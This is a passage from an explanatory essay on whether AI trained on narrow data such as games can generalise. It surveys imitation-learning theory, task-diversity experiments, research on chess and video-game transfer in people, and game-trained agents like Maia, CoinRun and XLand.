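Another assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. It may well be unable to represent a human player's policy, which can depend on things the network never sees. When it cannot, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the error of next-token prediction can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and that an efficient method is unlikely to do much better in the worst case. In the simulated control tasks of *To Distill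 or Decide?* (2025), behavioural cloning got markedly worse as tasks became longer, and DAgger less so. The paper attributes the difference from Foster and colleagues' experiments mainly to policies that could not represent the expert.

Human records also contain blunders. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that should match a good expert but sees only a noisy version, in which some other action may replace the expert's at each step. If the chance of replacement is 5%, about one 40-move recording in eight is free of noise, compared with about one 200-move recording in 28,500. The number of recordings needed can grow in roughly the same way, exponentially with the length of the task. A learner that can ask the noisy expert what to do in situations it reaches itself needs far fewer examples, and the number grows only as a power of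 the length. Their interactive method clearly beat training on recordings when the task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, with an expert that was wrong 20% of the time.

Robots face a harder version of the problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem well behaved. Plain behavioural cloning avoids this if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out over the possible situations, so more varied data from a single task can produce a better imitator.

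All these guarantees assume that the imitator faces the same environment as the expert. They apply to generalisation within a domain, such as when copying chess players produces a good chess player. Even there, success depends on the variety of situations, the quality of the play and whether anyone can correct the imitator, as well as the number of games.

### How many tasks produce a general solution

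To study the effect of variety directly, researchers have built toy worlds where they can count the tasks and measure the distance between them. Most of this work is about in-context learning, in which a model with fixed parameters learns a new task from examples in its input.

The usual toy problem is linear regression. Each task is defined by a list of D numbers, w, which the model never sees. Each example consists of another list of D numbers, x, and a single number, y, which is the sum of the products of the matching entries of w and x, usually plus a little random noise. If w is (2, −1) and x is (1, 3), then y is 2 − 3 = −1 before noise. The model reads a series of examples from one task and has to predict y for the next x, so it must work out w or something equivalent.

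#### Counting tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on problems with D = 8 and up to 16 examples each. They trained each main model on 128 million sequences drawn from a fixed number of distinct tasks, M, and compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first, the memoriser, is given the M training tasks and finds which of them best fit the examples. The second, ridge regression, is a general method that uses no information about the training tasks and can estimate any w.

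With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, performing excellently on the tasks it had trained on and poorly on new ones. As M rose, it moved towards ridge regression, the general method. Until M reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the model more of a memoriser and worse at new tasks. Above that threshold, the extra sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

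This result bears on the weakest step of the narrow-data argument, the assumption that a network learns little beyond what reduces its loss. With M fixed tasks, memorising them gives the lowest possible training loss, so training, if anything, discouraged the transformers from solving tasks outside the list. Above the threshold, they still learned the general method, even though its training loss was slightly higher. Raventós and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias in the network and its training allows the model to generalise beyond its training tasks. A smaller transformer switched to the general method at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise. An explicit penalty on large parameters also lowered the threshold, though it made the predictions worse.

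The threshold rose only in proportion to the dimension D, from about 16,000 tasks at D = 8 to about 33,000 at D = 16 and about 66,000 at D = 32. If a method needed a training task close to every possible new task, the number of training tasks required would grow exponentially with D.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) derives a transition mathematically for a much simpler network, which keeps only a stripped-down form of the transformer's central operation. The paper defines κ = k/d, where k is the number of distinct training tasks and d is the dimension, called D above. It measures memorisation as the model's error on new tasks minus its error on training tasks. When the number of examples per problem and the amount of training data are both very large relative to the dimension, this difference falls linearly as κ rises towards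 1 and is zero above 1. A problem with 100 dimensions thus needs about 100 different tasks, because fewer would leave some directions in the space of tasks unexplored.

For Raventós and colleagues' main model, the threshold corresponds to a κ between 2,048 and 4,096. This threshold marks where additional data begin to help with new tasks, whereas Lu and colleagues' marks where the gap between performance on old and new tasks closes in an idealised limit. The two thresholds also come from very different networks. Lu and colleagues trained some ordinary transformers too, and in these the gap closed at a κ somewhat below 1. Even for linear regression, learners do not all become general at the same number of tasks.

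#### Spreading tasks out

In both of these studies, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues instead left part of the space of tasks out of training. Each task is an arrow of fixed length, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. They took the training tasks from a cap around one pole and tested on the whole surface.

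A cap's half-angle is the angle from its pole to its edge, so a 90-degree cap is a hemisphere and a 180-degree cap is the full sphere. When trained on tasks from caps below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, although tasks near the opposite pole were still more than 50 degrees from the nearest training task. Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120 degrees in every dimension they tested, starting from three, and in networks with two, three and ten layers. Noise in the examples moved it to about 135 degrees.

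However, a 120-degree cap covers 75% of an ordinary sphere, and about 94% of all possible tasks in the ten-dimensional problems that most of the experiments used. The transformers did generalise to a region with no training tasks, but that region was small and surrounded by training data.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different caps and different numbers of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap solved new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere. This is the most suggestive of these results for games because it separates the number of tasks from their spread, and a million chess problems resemble many tasks from a narrow cap.

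Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a partial explanation of the 120-degree threshold. They prove that the kind of simplified network Lu and colleagues studied can generalise to every task in the span of its training tasks, meaning every task built by adding and scaling them. For example, a model trained only on tasks that point north or east can also handle north-east. It can't handle a task that points upwards, and its error grows with the task's angle above the ground. The span can't fully explain the threshold, because even a narrow cap contains tasks that together span the entire space.

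Training on more tasks can also increase error. Letey and colleagues calculated the error when the training and test tasks emphasise different directions. It fell steadily as κ rose if the two were well matched, but sometimes rose with every additional task if they were badly matched. A plausible reason is that more tasks teach the model more exactly which directions matter in training, which hurts performance when other directions matter in the test. The researchers also found cases where the best training distribution differed from the test distribution.

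#### The distance from toy tasks to games and language

In these experiments, every task is a list of perhaps ten numbers, and the distance between two tasks is the angle between their lists. One method, close to textbook least squares, solves all of them, so a model that finds it has nothing more to learn. No single known method solves chess, algebra and comforting a friend. Nobody knows how to measure the distance between chess and algebra, or what fraction of all human tasks a library covers. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, and so how to measure its diversity.

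Even in linear regression, training on more varied tasks may not prepare a transformer for every kind of shift. Goddard and colleagues list studies in which transformers failed when the distribution of the inputs changed, when the relation between inputs and answers took a new form, or when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks. Learning a new game usually changes the inputs, the rules and the goal together. The toy results therefore can't be used to calculate how many games would be enough, and researchers have had to measure the effect of adding environments directly. The toy results do show that a network can switch from memorising to a general solution when trained on a finite and incomplete set of tasks.

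### What a general agent must have learned

Other theorems show what a competent agent must know. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a model of that environment, meaning that its policy contains the information needed to predict the results of each action.

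The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it 70% of the time, and the agent is about to make 100 attempts. It must first choose whether to aim for at most r openings or for more than r. A competent agent aims for more than r if r is 20, and for at most r if r is 95. An observer who varies r finds that the agent switches at about 70, which implies that each push has about a 70% chance of opening the door. Repeating this for every action in every state recovers the whole model. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at achieving its goals and as the goals involve more steps.

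The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to a given length, including odd ones like counting how often a door opens. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model. The original proof also assumed that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes these two restrictions.

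In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem about changes in the environment rather than changes of goal. They showed that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that the changes matter to its decision, and that the decision does not affect the variables in the model.

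*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. But the theorem shows that an agent competent at a range of goals must have a model of its environment, and having such a model doesn't guarantee that competence. AlphaZero had a perfect model of chess because its designers gave it the exact rules, yet it could pursue only one goal in the game.

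The theorem implies that an agent able to reach any legal chess position on request, or to lose in exactly thirty moves, would have to encode the rules of chess but nothing else. An agent competent in conversation has to predict how people respond to what it says, and the information it needs to do this must come from its training data or its designers. A chess archive contains almost none of that information. This supports the narrow-data argument more firmly than the failed guarantee in Ben-David's theorem does, because the agent demonstrably needs the missing information.

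The theorem leaves open how many goals a developer would have to train on. Richens and colleagues identify small sets of simple goals, which they call universal, and show that any agent competent at these must already have a model of its environment. Within a single environment, then, training on a short, well-chosen list of goals may work as well as training on a very long one.

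## Whether game skill transfers in people

Some AI papers justify training models on games by citing research on people as evidence that play builds general abilities. One example is the paper that introduced ViGaL, a method of training vision-language models on simple video games. Psychologists have studied the transfer of skills for more than a century, and most of their evidence is against large effects outside the game.

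Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a skill carries over to a closely related task, from far transfer, in which the two tasks are only loosely related. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) give driving a different model of car as an example of near transfer. Getting better at mathematics by learning Latin or chess would be far transfer. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. If they were right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

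Studies of people can only test what a game adds to what they already know. A ten-year-old who takes up chess has spent more than 40,000 waking hours talking, counting and dealing with other people, so 30 hours of lessons add less than 0.1% to her experience. If her maths marks rise, chess may have sharpened an ability she already had, and if they don't, she may already have learned elsewhere whatever chess could have taught her. The closest machine counterpart is a pretrained language model given some game training. AlphaZero started from random parameters and has no human counterpart, because every child who learns chess also learns many other things.

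### What chess experts remember

In the 1960s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot reported that chess masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, while weaker players could not. Yet masters considered no more moves than weaker players when choosing what to play.

Chase and Simon (*Perception in Chess*, 1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position with about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to set it up from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

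The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a pattern of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces. To look for chunks, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed how long they paused between placing one piece and the next. They took a pause of more than two seconds as a sign that the player had moved on to a new chunk.

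The master also complained that some of the real positions looked "unreasonable". Several came from games between weaker players or from the middle of an exchange. With calmer positions from masters' games, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly instead of 62%. He did best with positions similar to those he had studied, as does a network trained on an archive.

Experts remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks went on to teach that they have no advantage. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players beat the weakest on random boards in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 experiment, which had three players. On random boards, players recall about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five in real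 positions. Chunks can explain this advantage too, because a player who knows more patterns will find a few of them by chance even on a random board. A computer simulation of chess memory produced the same effect.

The evidence so far concerns memory for chess positions, so chess might still improve reasoning. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) But chess may attract people who already reason well. To find out whether chess improves reasoning, researchers have to decide who learns it and who doesn't.

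### Teaching chess in schools

Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016), in *Chess in Schools*, ran a randomised trial of chess lessons with 4,009 pupils at 100 English primary schools. During the 2013/14 school year, experienced players gave the chess group, who were nine or ten years old, 30 hours of lessons that were meant to replace subjects such as music or physical education. In national tests a year after the lessons ended, the researchers found no evidence of a benefit in mathematics, reading or science, and none for children from poorer families who received free school meals. The teachers had been very positive about the effect of the lessons on pupils' skills and behaviour.

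The final analysis compared 1,965 pupils who had learned chess with 1,900 who had not, and the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which does not rule out a small benefit. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019) reviewed large school trials and found that the range of effects compatible with the data was on average 0.30 standard deviations wide. On the mathematics test in England, where a standard deviation was 20 percentage points, a range that wide would extend three points either side of the estimate.

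Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, made two further objections. An early benefit could have faded during the year before the test, and about half the pupils scored above 75% in mathematics, which left the best of them little room to improve. Foley's listed affiliation was the charity that had taught the lessons. Both objections are reasonable, but a lasting improvement in general reasoning should still have raised the marks of the weaker half.

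The English trial compared chess with ordinary school life. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) describes two Italian experiments that also compared chess with other board games. In the first, which had 233 pupils, some classes had 25 hours of chess, others had 25 hours of checkers, and the rest had only their normal lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the average scores, adjusted for age and earlier results, were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal lessons, and chance could easily explain the differences. In the second, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class scored 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the class that kept its normal lessons 2.60. There was only one class of each kind, so other differences between the classes could account for these results.

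Chess may help more when the teacher uses it to teach mathematics. In the Danish study *Your move*, a chess-based lesson replaced one mathematics lesson a week, and the effects on mathematics scores were mostly positive. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict this, because both the lessons and the test involved mathematics.

### Why the gains shrink with better comparisons

Chess lessons looked much more useful in earlier studies. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations overall and 0.38 in mathematics. If scores follow a bell curve, the mathematics gain would put the average chess pupil ahead of about 65% of the comparison group.

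But nearly all these studies used a passive control group, meaning children who carried on as usual. The chess pupils also had a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor and teachers who expected them to improve. Suppose any exciting new club raises test scores by three points and chess itself adds one more. The chess pupils would then gain four points more than children with no club, but only one point more than an active control group, such as a checkers club.

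Sala and Gobet found this pattern in other kinds of training. Music lessons appeared to raise children's cognitive and school results by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, but by only 0.03 compared with active ones. For exercises that train working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Near transfer from these exercises to other memory tasks remained with active control groups, at 0.44 compared with 0.46 for passive ones.

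An active control group can hide a real benefit if the control activity is just as useful. If chess and checkers improved reasoning equally, comparing them would show no difference. The first Italian experiment is some evidence against such a shared benefit, because neither game did better than normal lessons.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses with a total of 21,968 participants. Their estimates correct for publication bias, which is researchers' tendency to publish studies that found an effect more often than studies that didn't. The figures below are for far transfer, in standard deviations.

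| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The corrected figure for chess is based on only three groups of children. Across all kinds of training, the average fell from 0.12 to 0.00, and Gobet and Sala concluded that the remaining differences between the kinds were sampling noise. They therefore rejected the common defence that some programmes work and others don't.

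Au and colleagues challenged Gobet and Sala's account of control groups with another large review, which found no meaningful difference between active and passive ones. Gobet and Sala replied that the review had mixed near with far transfer and counted some studies more than once. Gobet and Sala produced many of the meta-analyses they combined, so these are not independent confirmations.

Some school trials have had better results. *Improving short-term memory can boost maths skills* (Education Business) describes one in which pupils who had working-memory training made three months' more progress in mathematics than similar pupils at schools that had not been offered the programme. Because of this comparison, the trial could not separate the effect of the training from that of extra attention.

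### Action video games and attention

The best case for broad benefits from a game comes from shooting games, which require players to react quickly while following many things at once. In a typical experiment, people who seldom play video games spend 10 to 50 hours on either a shooter or a slower comparison game such as *The Sims*, and take the same tests before and after. Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, put the shooter group's average advantage at 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations on tests that look nothing like the games.

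Their explanation is that shooter games improve attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. Since people must first find out what matters in a new task, better attention should help them learn it faster, even if they start no better than anyone else. Bavelier and Green describe two experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, in which people played for 45 hours over about three months. The shooter group then learned a visual task and a memory task faster than the comparison group. Learning new tasks faster is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

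In a study of 160 Italian children, half spent 12 hours playing an action game designed for children, and the others used the educational program Scratch. The action group improved more in reading speed and accuracy, and the difference was still there six months later.

Critics doubt the size of these effects. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018), in *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability*, pooled 359 results from training studies and found little or no overall benefit. Gobet and Sala point out that Green and Bavelier's studies found much larger effects than anyone else's. They attribute this to results that were left out of the original papers or wrongly presented as coming from separate samples, and note that Green and Bavelier have published corrections. Placebo effects are not the main issue, since Gobet and Sala found none in video-game training. Bavelier's group also acknowledges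 publication bias. Bediou, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Action Video Game Impact on Perceptual, Attentional, and Cognitive Skills*, estimated that published effects were on average 30% larger than effects in the full literature, though they still found robust gains in attention and spatial ability.

Even if the gains are real, they seem to depend on what the game demands. In *Enhancing perceptual and attentional skills requires common demands*, Oei and Patterson (2015) had people play one of four action games for 20 hours. The game with the heaviest demands on attention improved performance on two attention tests, a less demanding game improved performance on only one of them, and the other two games had no effect.

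Recent work on children fits this. In *Virtual reality and tablet cognitive training improve attention and academic skills* (2026), 158 children aged eight and nine did 30 sessions of either an attention game or another activity that they had equal reason to think would help. The game improved attention, but the players' reading and mathematics improved no more than the other children's. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, a 2026 review of nine studies, found consistent gains in the abilities that the games trained, but mixed and often absent effects on schoolwork and daily life. Bavelier and Green themselves say that few studies show gains in planning or reasoning, the abilities AI developers usually hope to improve with games.

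### Learning an unfamiliar game

The effect of people's earlier experience is easier to see when they learn a new game. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 graduate students to play one of three games repeatedly, and analysed at least 11 games from each student. One of the three was Othello on a 6×6 board, in which beginners often choose the move that flips the most discs, although this can leave them with few good moves later. The researchers measured how often players fell into such traps and how well they chose in critical positions.

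Most players improved within about ten games. Ten of the 11 Othello players and 11 of the 12 Four in a Row players got better at critical decisions. In the third game, where players place walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board, all nine got better at closing its escape routes.

The researchers ran the same games with four kinds of language-model agent that keep notes or other records of past games but do not train their parameters on the game. The agents sometimes improved, but the gains often disappeared in later games. The agents recorded sensible principles, such as keeping many moves available, and then chose moves that violated them. This somewhat supports Byrnes's doubt that notes can replace changes to a network's parameters, though other designs might do better.

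The experiment did not test whether the students improved at anything else. They had no recent practice at these games, but they already knew about lines, enclosures and opponents who plan ahead, and they could apply that knowledge within ten games.

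## Models trained from scratch on games

Unlike a person, a neural network can start learning a game with no prior experience. If it trains from scratch and only on games, all its abilities come from the games and from the design of the network and its training. Such models therefore give the cleanest test of the narrow-data argument. Most of the experiments date from before 2025, because developers now tend to build game-playing agents on pretrained models, as Google DeepMind did with SIMA 2.

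### Predicting the moves of weak and strong players

The best-studied imitator of human chess is Maia, a family of networks that predict which move a player of a given strength will make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained networks of AlphaZero's design on human games instead of self-play. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating was 1525. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each group. Maia takes the position and the last six moves by each side as input, and it doesn't search ahead. Adding a search made its predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

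The Maia chess networks were tested on how well they predicted human moves in about 500,000 positions for each rating group. The test left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to 53%, and each network did best on players rated close to those it had trained on. Weakened versions of Stockfish, which could only look a few moves ahead, predicted 33% to 41% of the moves. All of these versions predicted strong players better than weak ones, so limiting how far ahead a strong program looks does not make it play like a weak human.

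When players made a serious error, Maia predicted the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, so these errors were not purely random. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* (2020), which reports the result, concludes that there is such a thing as an "1100-rated style". Styles at different levels overlap a great deal, though. The networks trained on the weakest and strongest groups chose the same move in 65% of positions.

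Later versions of Maia are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Maia-3, introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts 57.1% of moves on a different test set, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks. Nobody should expect accuracy near 100%, because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. GPT-3.5, an older language model trained on general text, beat the original Maia with 53.7% on the same test set as Maia-3, although it also saw the earlier moves of each game. Maia-3 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 with less than a two-thousandth as many parameters. So narrow training can teach the narrow skill to a much smaller model, but broad training had also taught GPT-3.5 a fair amount of it.

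Game records also contain information about individuals, but only about how they play chess. Researchers have reliably identified players from a few of their games. Further training on one person's games improves Maia's predictions of that person's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, according to *Matilda* (2026). This takes at least 5,000 of their games, though newer methods need only about 20.

#### What the network knows when it plays badly

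A model trained to imitate human players may learn more than its moves show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which the chess model Maia-2 blunders when set to the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher settings. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, almost regardless of the rating setting. Even when the network imitated a beginner who overlooks a threat, it usually represented the threat internally.

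The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which contains about 8% of the parameters, to choose the best move. In new positions of this kind, the network's success rate at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A test of behaviour can therefore badly underestimate what a network has learned. This matters for any claim that game training taught a model nothing beyond the game, although the hidden knowledge here was still about chess. The result doesn't show that copying beginners teaches a network to judge positions like an expert, because Maia-2 had trained on strong players too.

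#### Imitation in a video game

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in Bleeding Edge, a team video game, using only the screen image and the controller inputs. They then placed it at the start of a match, where a player has to cross an island to one of three launch pads. This takes a good player about ten seconds.

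The network reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as people do. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached one. Jelley and colleagues attribute many of the failures to differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the recordings included 13 characters and the test used one. After further training on 300 successful crossings with that character, the success rate rose to 89%. A network trained only on those crossings reached about 80% and was worse at recovering when it strayed from the usual routes. General experience of the game therefore helped the network with a specific task, and the most useful part may have been the messy situations missing from the 300 successful crossings.

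### Outplaying the players it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate players can play much better than the best of them. They trained transformers on Lichess games written out as text, with no board and no statement of the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three low settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

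The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the strongest players it learned from, an advantage that should earn it about 95% of the points against them.

The explanation is that picking the model's most probable move works like taking a vote among the players it imitates. Suppose 100 weak players face the same position, where they can capture a queen. Forty of them do, and the other 60 split evenly among six bad moves. A perfect imitator gives the capture a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays like the average member of the group and misses the queen 60% of the time. If it always picks the most probable move, it takes the queen every time.

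Developers control this with the temperature setting, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the capture has a weight of 0.16 and the six bad moves have 0.01 each, so the model takes the queen 73% of the time. When τ is close to zero, it almost always takes the queen. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting, where each player is equally likely to have supplied any move, an ideal imitator at τ = 1 can't beat the best player in the data, because its expected result is the average of theirs. The ratings of about 1500 came from play at τ = 0.001.

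The vote only works if people make different mistakes. If all 60 players had fallen for the same trap, their mistake would have been the most probable move, and a low temperature would have made the model play it every time. This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 did choose less varied moves than the weaker groups. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique.

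Because most positions in a game are unique, there is also no literal vote on most moves. The network has to treat similar positions alike, so that what it learns from one player's game affects how it plays in another's. This is generalisation, but only to new positions. In an analysis of 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the change made a large difference, which is what one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders.

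This supports the varied-data view less than it may seem to, because the variety that helped was in the errors of people who were all playing chess. More of that variety would only make the model better at chess. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up with made-up facts instead of games, and found that other kinds of variety in the training data have different effects. With 100 simulated authors who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model reached over 80% accuracy by, in effect, taking a vote among them. When the simulated authors shared misconceptions, a model could still surpass them all if each wrote mostly about what they knew. The hardest test was to combine two facts when no single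 author knew both. A model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% if it first wrote down the intermediate step. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples of combined facts in the training data. These models had already trained on ordinary text, so the experiment can't show what a network would do from scratch. But combining separate pieces of knowledge is closer to general intelligence than correcting blunders is, and the models needed examples of it in their training data.

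### How many levels before a new one

Reinforcement learners have no human errors to copy, but they can memorise the levels they train on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) tested for this with CoinRun, the platform game with computer-generated levels, which was built for the purpose. Agents learned from the screen image to reach a coin at the far end of each level without hitting an obstacle. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and only the number of different levels varied. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each one roughly 20,000 times, while an agent with an unlimited supply saw about two million levels, nearly all of them only once.

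The researchers also tested agents in random mazes. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed.

| Levels in training | CoinRun, practised levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, practised levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 92 | 68 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 99 | 98 |

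An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels appeared to have mastered the game when tested only on those levels. It needed about 4,000 training levels to do nearly as well on new ones, and mazes required more than ten times as many. Since the amount of practice was constant, the improvement must have come from the variety. The network's design also mattered, as a smaller, older type trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels completed only 88% of new ones. Making the agent act partly at random while training on 500 levels also helped, presumably because it could no longer rely on one memorised route.

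*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they played unseen levels as well as practised ones. In many of the games, beyond a certain number of levels, training on more levels also raised scores on the practised ones. The researchers think this happens because easy levels teach skills that the agent needs for harder ones.

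In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and the agent had to start again from the first whenever it failed. Researchers had trained agents on the classic Atari games in roughly this way. The agents became good at the first several levels but seldom got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. High scores on a game with fixed levels are therefore weak evidence that an agent can play even that game, let alone another.

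All the new levels came from the same generators as the old ones. Each generator has a limited set of platforms, monsters and walls, and several thousand levels seem to be enough to cover it. A CoinRun agent trained on more levels would still not have encountered a game in which coins are dangerous.

### New games in a familiar world

DeepMind generated new games as well as new levels. In its XLand environment, players move through a simulated three-dimensional landscape containing coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player's goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or seeing an opponent who can't see them. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch on about 700,000 such games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent had a first-person view of the landscape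 and received a formal description of its own goal, but not of other players' goals.

The researchers kept some games out of training, including versions of Hide and Seek and Capture the Flag, and the agents played these well without further practice. The agents also scored in every test task that people could solve, though to score they needed to meet their goal in only one of a task's 900 time steps. When an agent did not know what to do, it often used the crude but general method of moving things around until it recognised that it had reached its goal, and then stopping.

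Variety alone was not enough, because agents trained on a fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed. The training procedure had to keep choosing tasks that suited the agents' current abilities. When agents trained this way were given 100 million more steps on a new task, which took about half an hour of computing, their scores often rose sharply. Agents that started the same task from scratch often failed completely. This is direct evidence that practice at many games can help with another one.

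However, the new games had the same controls, physics, shapes and list of possible relations as the old ones. Capture the Flag was a new game, but its goal was to bring two cubes to a particular floor, and the agents had handled cubes and floors hundreds of thousands of times. The result resembles the finding in linear regression that a network can solve new combinations of the tasks it trained on.

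#### AdA and learning within a few trials

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) made the rules of XLand variable. A task could now include a rule such as "if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears", and the game could hide all or part of the rule from the player. More than 10^40 tasks were possible. The team trained an agent called AdA to discover such rules by experiment. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returned to its starting state but the agent kept its memory. It could therefore try one pair of objects, see them disappear without producing anything useful, and avoid that pair next time.

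AdA's parameters stayed fixed during testing, and all the learning happened in its memory. On 30 new tasks, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as trained human players did. It also did better if it was first shown a demonstration.

AdA had a large number of tasks to train on, but most were too hard or too easy to teach it anything, so the training again had to select suitable ones. Networks that could look back at particular past moments were able to adapt in this environment, but a standard recurrent network, which has to compress everything it has seen into a single running summary, could not. Performance also improved with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the richness of the training tasks.

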